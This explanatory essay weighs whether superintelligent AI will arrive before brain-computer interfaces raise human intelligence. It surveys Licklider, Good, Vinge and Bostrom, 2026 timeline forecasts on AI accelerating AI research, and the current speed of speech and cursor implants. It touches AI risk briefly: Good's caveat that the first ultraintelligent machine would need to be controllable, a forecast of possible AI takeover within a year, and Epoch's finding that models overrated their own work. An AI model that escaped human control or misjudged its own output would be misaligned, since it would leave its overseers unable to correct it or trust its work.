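# Whether superintelligent AI will arrive before brain-computer interfaces matter

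## What are the two paths, and why are they said to be in a race?

People who expect intelligence to go well beyond its present human level usually have one of two routes in mind. The first is to build it in machines through artificial intelligence (AI), whose most advanced form would be superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The second is to add it to people through augmentation, meaning any lasting increase in what human minds can do, whether it comes from a brain implant, genes, drugs or a detailed computer model of a brain. Writers have compared the two since at least 1960, usually as a race, because if machines get far enough ahead soon enough, the effort to improve people may come too late to change anything.

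In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what the intellect would run on, so cultured brain tissue could qualify. Most people now use the word only for machines, as Elon Musk does when he refers to "digital superintelligence", and the race only makes sense under that narrower definition.

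Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one step below superintelligence, is an AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The transition from AGI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, and it counts as fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the year in which a given level of AI arrives, so somebody with "short timelines" puts most of the probability on the next few years.

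For human augmentation, the size of the gain matters as well as when it arrives. A few extra IQ points from better childhood nutrition would count as augmentation, but nobody expects them to decide the race. People who weigh augmentation against AI usually have in mind strong augmentation, which means an increase large enough to turn an average person into a genius, or a genius into someone smarter than anyone before them.

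### Reading, writing and information rates

A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain, writing signals into it, or both. To read signals, electrodes in or on the brain pick up the electrical activity of nerve cells, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movement or sound. Nautilus' *We've Got News for You About Supercharging Your Brain* (2022) describes how the neurosurgeon Edward Chang placed a thin sheet of electrodes on the brain of "Pancho", a 36-year-old man who had lost his speech. The sheet picked up signals from the nerve cells that control the mouth and larynx, and a port on top of his head passed them to a computer.

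Electrodes can also write to the nervous system by passing small currents into nerve tissue, as a cochlear implant does with the hearing nerve. The brain then has to learn what the resulting sensations stand for. A device that only reads works like a hands-free keyboard, taking words or commands from a person without sending anything back to the brain. More ambitious hopes, such as perfect recall or instant arithmetic, also require the answer to reach the person. If it appears on a screen, the implant only needs to read; otherwise it must write as well.

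Engineers compare such devices by information rate, measured in bits per second. One bit can answer one yes-or-no question. If a user picks from N equally likely symbols, each pick carries log₂N bits, and r error-free picks per second give a rate of r × log₂N bits per second. With 26 letters and a space, each pick carries log₂27, or about 4.75 bits, so someone who selects one character a second sends about 4.75 bits per second. Real text carries less because letters are partly predictable (a "u" after a "q" adds almost no information), and mistakes reduce the rate further. The rate also doesn't measure how useful the content is, so television static can have a very high rate even though viewers learn nothing from it.

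### How the idea of a race took shape

People have expected machines to win for about as long as electronic computers have existed. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

Nine years later, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) predicted the order of the two paths. He hoped that people and computers would become about as interdependent as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other to survive. He did not expect this partnership to last. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers working together would make the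 main intellectual advances.

Licklider based the length of the interim on the estimate of a study group working on Air Force problems, which had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. That left twenty years from 1960, and he allotted five to developing the partnership and fifteen to using it. He added that the "15 may be 10 or 500", so machines would take over around 1975 on his low figure and around 2465 on his high one. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but his argument hardly needs one, because five years of development would be worth it for even ten years of use, which he thought would be the most intellectually exciting in history. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads the paper in much the same way, as a case that augmentation may be a passing phase on the way to full automation and still last long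 enough to deserve serious thought.

Licklider wanted to augment fairly humble work. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching for data, converting it into comparable form, and plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had plotted them. He admitted that one subject is a tiny sample. Still, the result explains why his list of requirements included shared computers, better memory and better programming languages, but not surgery. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", though he added that their nervous systems have many channels active in parallel. The narrowness of the human channel later became a main selling point for implants.

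In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote at the research institute SRI, Douglas Engelbart set out to help people understand complex problems faster and better, and solve some that had seemed insoluble. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their language, tools and methods. He borrowed the term "intelligence amplification" from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, but said explicitly that it did not mean trying to raise native human intelligence. He thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limited a person's achievements. To show how much depends on tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and he asked what sort of civilization would have developed with such a clumsy writing instrument.

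If Engelbart was right about the bottleneck, better tools can provide much of the gain from augmentation without altering the brain. The case for funding implants or genetic enhancement depends on his being wrong, or at least on the gains from better tools eventually running out.

He also advised pursuing the quickest gains first and using the extra effectiveness to get the next ones. His first target was computer programming.

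I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described a similar loop without people in it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote Good sometimes leave out.

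Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he wrote that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. His prediction was wrong, which is a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but his argument about what happens after the first machine is built does not depend on when it is built.

Good's loop makes the order of arrival seem so important because it would keep widening a small lead for machines. Without it, machines might edge past people over a long period, with plenty of time for people to improve as well. A commenter on *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to part of a later book by Bostrom, rewrote Good's paragraph with "person" in place of "machine" and asked whether the same loop would work for people. One person replied that it looked fine, with the same caveats as the original. Another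 was more doubtful about both versions, arguing that an ultraintelligent wasp could outdo every other wasp at everything and still be unable to build a simple computer. The two loops look alike on paper, but in practice each cycle would take much longer for people. A new version of a program can be ready in months, while a child with better genes needs about two decades to grow up and start improving anybody else.

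Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, brought the two paths together under a deadline. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen:

- computers that "wake up" as superhuman minds
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
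- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

He pointed out that all but the last depend largely on computer hardware. This complicates the idea of a race, since AI and interfaces would both speed up or slow down with progress in chips.

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. Most of what he had in mind was ordinary by later standards, such as portable network access, better software for teams, and chess tournaments open to human-computer pairs. He also considered direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick from menus. At 4.75 bits a letter, that is about 21 letters a second, or some 200 words a minute, which is faster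 than most people talk. Tapping into the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but only with an enormous web of electrodes in exactly the right places. Adding a connection of that size to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He suggested putting the electrode grid into an animal embryo and letting the brain grow around it, which suggests he thought such a connection was a distant prospect.

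Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was the safer path, but he was left unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that amplified humans, with their evolutionary history of deadly competition, might be less kind than a mind built from scratch.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compiled these possibilities into the list that most later writers start from. The table follows the summaries in *SRG 4* and *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams with notes.

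| Path | How it would work | Where Bostrom thought it led |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Software, whether or not it borrows from the brain | Full superintelligence, by a less clear and possibly abrupt route |
| Whole brain emulation | Scan a preserved brain slice by slice, map its connections and run the model on a computer | Full superintelligence, after enough gradual progress |
| Biological cognition | Better nutrition, and above all genetic selection | Perhaps a weak form of superintelligence, and faster progress on AI and emulation |
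| Brain-computer interfaces | Implants that connect a brain to a computer | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |
| Networks and organizations | Better communication, incentives and ways of pooling knowledge | Gradual gains, which also help AI and emulation along |

Interfaces fare worst, mainly because surgery is risky and eyes and hands are already hard to improve on. Bostrom was more positive about biological enhancement. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that perhaps the most attractive path would be to enhance people first, for instance by genetic engineering, and have them build the machines. He said this would not let people keep up, because smarter people would advance computer science faster and machines would overtake them sooner. He still favoured it because he wanted more competent people in charge when that happened.

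### Four things "matter" can mean

Bostrom's position suggests that augmentation might be important even if it doesn't win the race. Whether interfaces "matter" before superintelligence arrives depends on what "matter" means, and there are at least four possible meanings.

If restoring a lost function is enough for a brain-computer interface to matter, then interfaces that matter have already arrived before superintelligence. Pancho got his implant in 2019, and cochlear implants are decades older.

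A brain-computer interface might matter because healthy people buy it. Whether that happens before superintelligence depends on the product. Companies have sold headbands that read brain waves through the scalp for more than a decade, so on a generous reading interfaces already matter in this sense. Elective brain surgery is a much bigger commitment, and healthy people could easily start buying implants only after superintelligence arrives, or never. Sales would also be weak evidence of any effect on intelligence, since a healthy person might want an implant for games or for answering messages without a phone.

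A stricter standard is that the interface measurably raises thinking ability. To test this, researchers would give people hard problems with and without the device, letting those without it use an ordinary computer. The implant's benefit would be any improvement beyond what the computer provides. That could be a high bar, since Vinge guessed in 1993 that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Chang's implant was not built to pass such a test, and Nautilus described the medical results as miracles but added that "beyond the clinic is another story". Superintelligence could plausibly arrive before any interface meets this standard.

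Finally, an interface might matter because it changes how the arrival of superintelligence goes. Unlike the other standards, this one has a deadline. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Carl Shulman (2023) thinks people probably won't get very much out of the available enhancements before AGI. The enhancements also wouldn't let anyone keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, he argues, since the AI would go on improving while brains stayed roughly the same. If they help, he thinks it will be through better early decisions, above all success in aligning the first AGI (getting its goals and conduct to match what people intend).

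Suppose a method first works in year E, the people it helps need L years before they can do skilled work, that work takes D years, and superintelligence arrives in year S. The method can help with the arrival only if E + L + D is no later than S. A comment on *New cause area*, a post proposing that donors support human intelligence amplification, estimates that a child enhanced through embryo selection and born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, while AGI might arrive within 15. If it does, the child would be at least five to ten years too late to begin the work. For an implant in an adult, L might be only a year or two of practice, so whether implants can help in time depends mostly on E, the year one first works.

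Coming first is therefore not quite enough. A method that makes people smarter six months before superintelligence arrives would win the race on thinking ability, but could still come too late to help them prepare. Even a method that arrives in time might not have a good effect, because, as Bostrom points out, smarter people would build superintelligent machines sooner.

The argument is mostly about whether anything can substantially raise human thinking ability before superintelligence arrives, and whether that would change what happens when it does. Because these questions also apply to genetic enhancement, drugs and brain emulation, much of the debate treats implants as one method among several. Hardly anyone disputes that implants help patients, and consumer sales are a side issue.

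Some argue that enhancement is moot because superintelligence will probably arrive before any method can make people much smarter, so money and talent spent on such methods will not affect the outcome. Others reply that enhancement is a hedge, an investment that pays off mainly when the main expectation fails. They argue that AI may come later than expected, may be paused, or may be too dangerous to build without smarter people, and that enhancement would be valuable enough in those cases to be worth funding now.

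Some of the disagreement is about dates. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which concerns the dangers of human intelligence amplification (HIA), one person says enhancement is "very clearly" going to be a lot slower than superintelligence. A reply says there is quite a substantial chance of having enough time even for genetic methods, and that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much quicker. But people who agree that AI is ahead can still disagree about whether to fund enhancement. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers its title question "No" but still favours augmentation.

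The fullest statement of the hedge argument is *FAQ*, an essay on whether AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics (choosing or editing genes in embryos, eggs or sperm) to help. The essay accepts that near AGI would make reprogenetics less useful in expectation, but considers confidence such as "more than 80 per cent within 15 years" unjustified. It also argues that very few of the many people who believe AGI is close fund enhancement, because of that belief, and that this leaves the field badly underfunded even if they are right.

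## How soon might superintelligent AI arrive?

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI to 2027 or 2028. Their forecasts were for different events, some of which would come before superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people mean by a timeline: when a system with some particular ability exists, when it affects the physical world, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when AI is visibly in charge. Smarter people could help with the preparations only while human decisions can still change the outcome, but most published forecasts are for when a system with a particular ability will exist.

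The AI Futures Project made the most detailed of the new forecasts. This group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two events:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
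- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

All of the group's forecasters think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. TED-AI is close to superintelligence, though a system could qualify as TED-AI by only narrowly beating the experts. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

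Nextgov/FCW, a news site for US government technology staff, reported a similar change at the forecasting group Sentinel. Mowshowitz gives his own odds and describes the new views of AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
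| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. Extrapolating AI's "research taste" (roughly, its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027 for a SAR. Extrapolating how much staff think AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. In the group's simulation model, the median among runs that matched the latest evidence was February 2027.

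The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company, Anthropic. There is also reason to doubt the simulation's February date. Before the new evidence came in, even the simulation's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

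### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the biggest influence on the new forecasts. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

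The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 with other labs' models included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

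*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if the figure of two is right, individual researchers must have sped up by far more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it (compute) multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose each usually accounts for half of the growth, or 0.5 out of 1. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute 1.5 to double the total to 2, which is three times their old contribution.

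Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute), so tripling it without extra experiment compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra considers algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and compares it to every researcher having ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 in informal polls.

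Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such figures hard to believe. The polls consisted of emoji reactions on the company's internal chat. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

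OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its compute. Tadepalli converts this into a labour speedup of about 1.3, which would raise overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. This estimate is probably too low, because the question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided. OpenAI's researchers may also use AI differently from Anthropic's.

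Tadepalli's other explanation for the faster progress, an increase in experiment compute, is more persuasive. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experiment compute. Doubling experiment compute would raise overall progress to about 1.24 times its old pace, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more of it. Multiplying 1.24 by Tadepalli's 1.12 for labour gives about 1.4, which happens to match METR's estimate with other labs' models included but is well below two.

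Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where its compute goes. Anthropic says its AI, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

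The increase is striking, but Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate the work, and they depend on what counts as leading and how one divides research into tasks. The share of tasks AI leads also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 per cent of tasks AI leads had once taken 26 per cent of people's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the work would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A tenfold speedup would need AI to help a great deal with the other 74 per cent as well, which is possible because people can lead a task and still leave most of the labour to AI.

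Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of this data by the writer Benjamin Todd. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, much as in Good's loop.) On Todd's curve, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is weakest for the last stretch, because companies can automate the easiest tasks first, and the tasks left at the end may be much harder than those automated so far.

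Even if AI automates all of AI research in 2027, superintelligence might not follow at once. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation, but only moderately towards expecting a self-sustaining acceleration afterwards, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress. Tadepalli adds that progress outside AI research may need data that AI researchers can't easily collect. METR's evidence concerns only AI research, so it doesn't settle whether this is so, and it supports an early SAR much better than an early TED-AI.

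### How have recent forecasts done?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress over the past two years, so the dates above may not repeat the error of Good, who expected his ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

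Todd also found that his own forecast was too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He attributes part of his error to averaging two trends, which he did because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also misread low scores. On the usual curve, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

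Forecasters underestimated revenue as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Cotra also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software tasks. She uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI completes about half the time. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The new figure was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge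 the model.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and data up to July 2026 later raised that to about 75 per cent. They calculated that, at 65 per cent, the passage from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. By November Lifland and colleagues thought AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario, which may therefore have been too slow on the factor that matters most to its conclusion.

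The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier all year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off all its software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly shorter timelines in August, and the large change followed in November. A forecaster who has taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next revision, so three moves in the same direction suggest that the group was adjusting too slowly. It could also be overcorrecting now. Mowshowitz suspects that some people are overcorrecting and that others are belatedly accepting what the companies had been telling them for months.

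This evidence covers benchmarks, revenue and software, and nobody has a track record of forecasting superintelligence. The last two years are a good reason to distrust a forecast that assumes progress will slow down by itself. But even though forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, we can't tell from this how far those scores are from superintelligence.

### The case for later dates

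Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who campaigns for genetic enhancement, thinks success on the tests could be very far from actual AGI. He argued this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who largely accepted the scenario in *AI 2027*. Benson-Tilsen wanted to show that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. He thought people trying to reduce the danger were putting too much effort into plans that only help if AGI arrives sooner than that.

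He argues that solving hard problems is weaker evidence of general ability in an AI than in a person. Few people could solve them without being able to work out new things, but an AI has trained on an enormous record of people doing so and can pick up the skill without that ability. If so, high scores on law exams, programming tasks and olympiad problems may all reflect the same copying, and they could keep rising for years without bringing the missing ability any closer. There would be no trend to extrapolate, since nobody knows how many new ideas are needed to build a system that originates ideas, and those ideas could come next year or in several decades.

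This explains how systems with so much knowledge could contribute so few original ideas, which is hard to explain on short timelines. It also doesn't depend on any particular benchmark staying unsolved. It doesn't require that AGI is far off, only that nobody should be confident it is near.

Mathematics is a good test because an open problem has no published solution to copy. Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis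 with a mathematician guiding the approach. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

These results seriously weaken the claim that AI can only reproduce what people have already done, but a narrower claim about open-ended work survives. Mathematicians had already stated these problems, and a proof is either right or wrong, so a system can make many attempts and learn which ones fail. There is much less feedback on deciding which question to ask or inventing a concept that other people will find useful. Benson-Tilsen could reasonably say that he meant this kind of originality, but he could no longer support his argument with a long list of AI failures in mathematics.

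Some evidence supports the narrower version. In *Our latest work* (2026), the research group Epoch AI summarises a November test in which it gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which would be a serious handicap for a system meant to improve itself without supervision.

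OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index, but Astra averaged 65 per cent on the work tasks and Fable averaged 82 per cent. This matters for METR's estimate because METR's main published measure of acceleration is Anthropic's internal version of that index. These scores suggest that doubling the rate at which the index rises may not double the rate at which models become more useful. Still, Fable's score gives little reason to think that an essential ability is missing altogether. The test covers one organisation's work at one moment, so it doesn't show how quickly the remaining gap is closing.

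Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect rapid progress to continue, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. The flat employment figures fit this view. But their argument is mainly about what happens after a capability exists, so it gives little reason to change estimates of when superintelligence will arrive. It could mean that people will be able to change the outcome for longer after that.

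### A range to carry forward

A reasonable reader could put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 at about 20 per cent. This is below the AI Futures Project's range because the project's main evidence covers only AI research, comes from one company and is largely redacted. A much lower estimate would fit poorly with the record of the last two years. The same reader could put the chance at 50 per cent by about the end of 2030. This is consistent with Patel's new date and a couple of years later than Sentinel's, to allow for the open-ended work at which AI was still weak in Epoch's test.

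Benson-Tilsen's argument was a good reason to keep a lot of probability on the 2040s and later, and the mathematics results are a good reason to reduce that probability, but not to zero. About a 20 per cent chance of arrival after 2040 seems fair. That implies roughly 80 per cent within 15 years, which is at the edge of the confidence that the reprogenetics essay *FAQ* considers unjustified. These figures are judgements, and they assume that nobody imposes a long pause. They make 2028 to 2040 the central range, with about a one-in-five chance of arrival on each side.

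## What can brain-computer interfaces do today, and how fast are they improving?

With a brain implant, a paralysed person can now move a cursor about as fast as most people use a mouse, and someone who has lost their speech can produce text at about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Roughly 200 people have an implant of this kind, apparently all for medical reasons. The devices are getting more accurate and reliable quite quickly, but their speed has risen slowly. If superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by about 2030, implants may have only a few years to progress from restoring lost abilities to adding new ones.

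### From firing neurons to words

Most of these implants read the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When people try to speak or move a hand, neurons there still fire in distinctive patterns, even if injury or disease stops the signals from reaching the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for "T15", a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. He joined the trial in 2023, at age 45.

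Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the area of T15's motor cortex that controls speech. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode picks up the change along with a lot of background noise. The system samples each electrode 30,000 times a second, filters the signal and subtracts the noise that neighbouring electrodes share. It counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses −4.5 times that electrode's root-mean-square level, a measure of the signal's typical size. It also measures the signal's power, which includes activity too faint to count as spikes. These two measurements from each of the 256 electrodes produce 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

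A decoder then converts the numbers into speech sounds. T15's decoder is a neural network that gives a probability for each of the 39 sounds of American English every 80 milliseconds. Language software turns these probabilities into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. In simplified form, it looks for the word sequence W that maximises

P(signals | W) × P(W)

where P(signals | W) is how well the words fit the recording and P(W) is how likely somebody is to say them. The language software rescues many sentences in which the signals are unclear, but it can also produce fluent text that the person never intended. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, treat this as one of the main trade-offs in speech implants. T15's system once produced a request for "access to the premium waters for the anna doll", which he marked as incorrect.

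T15 moves a cursor by imagining that he is moving his hand. In its simplest form, the decoder computes v = Ax + b, where x is the list of electrode readings, v is the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed, and A and b are weights the computer learns. A separate decoder recognises an imagined gesture as a click.

To calibrate the speech decoder, researchers show T15 a sentence, he tries to say it, and the network adjusts until its output matches. For the cursor, he imagines moving towards a target at a known position. The signals drift from day to day, so the speech decoder keeps retraining in the background while he uses it. A newer cursor decoder cut the time he needed to gain control each day from 2 minutes to 0.8.

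Calibration works well for speech and movement because researchers can tell someone what to attempt. They can't specify an abstract thought nearly as precisely, so it's much harder to train a decoder to read one.

### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can work without a detailed understanding of the brain. It needs a reliable statistical link between a few hundred electrode readings and something the person is trying to do, and the person can see on the screen when it gets a word wrong. To write an idea into the brain, engineers would have to know which of that person's brain cells to activate and in what order. Calibration would also be slow, because only the person receiving the signal could report what it felt like.

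Electrodes also stimulate the brain imprecisely, because current spreads through tissue and activates many cells at once, including fibres that are only passing through. A stronger current reaches more cells but makes the pattern of activation less precise, and too much can damage tissue or set off a seizure. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, counts stimulation as an exposure on top of the risks of having the implant.

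Far more people have implants that write to the brain than implants that read from it. *On the Horizon* (2026), a technology review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that more than 200,000 people worldwide have had surgery for implants that stimulate the brain, for instance to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. These devices change how a brain region behaves without conveying information to it. Cochlear implants do convey information, and they work partly because the hearing nerve is organised by pitch. Designers therefore know roughly what pitch each electrode will produce, but nobody has a comparable map for facts or arguments.

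Vision is a more promising case, because the visual cortex contains a rough map of the visual field. Stimulating a point on it makes people see a spot of light. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, designed its Blindsight device to build images out of these spots, bypassing the eyes and the optic nerve. Neuralink's implant for reading brain activity has 1,024 electrodes, according to *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them* (Blackwell, 2026). A vision implant with that many electrodes, each producing a separate spot, would create a picture of only 32 by 32 dots. That could help a blind person a great deal, as coarse images from retinal implants have already helped some, but a sighted person would get far more from an ordinary screen.

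### What people have done with implants

Researchers usually test cursor control with a grid of squares, asking the user to click whichever one lights up. With N squares, the information rate in bits per second is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

T15 averaged 2.90 bits per second on a 14-by-14 grid, where each correct click counts as log₂195, or about 7.6 bits. That rate is equivalent to one correct click every 2.6 seconds.

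Neuralink's participants have scored much higher. The first, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024 and reached 9.51 bits per second on day 133, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. People without paralysis typically manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. By January 2026 several participants had exceeded 10, including one, Nick, who did so in his first week, according to Neuralink's figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

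Three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Going from 3.7 to about 10 bits per second in nine years is growth of roughly 12 per cent a year.

These comparisons are approximate because the score depends on the grid. On a 6-by-6 grid, which has larger squares, T15's rate with the same implant fell to 1.67, while he scored 2.59 with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. The implant was much better for small squares, where he scored only 0.80 with the eye tracker. Even for a paralysed person, the benefit of surgery depends on the task.

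Arbaugh reached his score with only about 15 per cent of his electrodes working. In Neuralink's second participant, 39 per cent were working. It's encouraging that software could make up for the loss of so many electrodes, but a healthy person would have good reason to hesitate before accepting an implant in which most of them might stop working.

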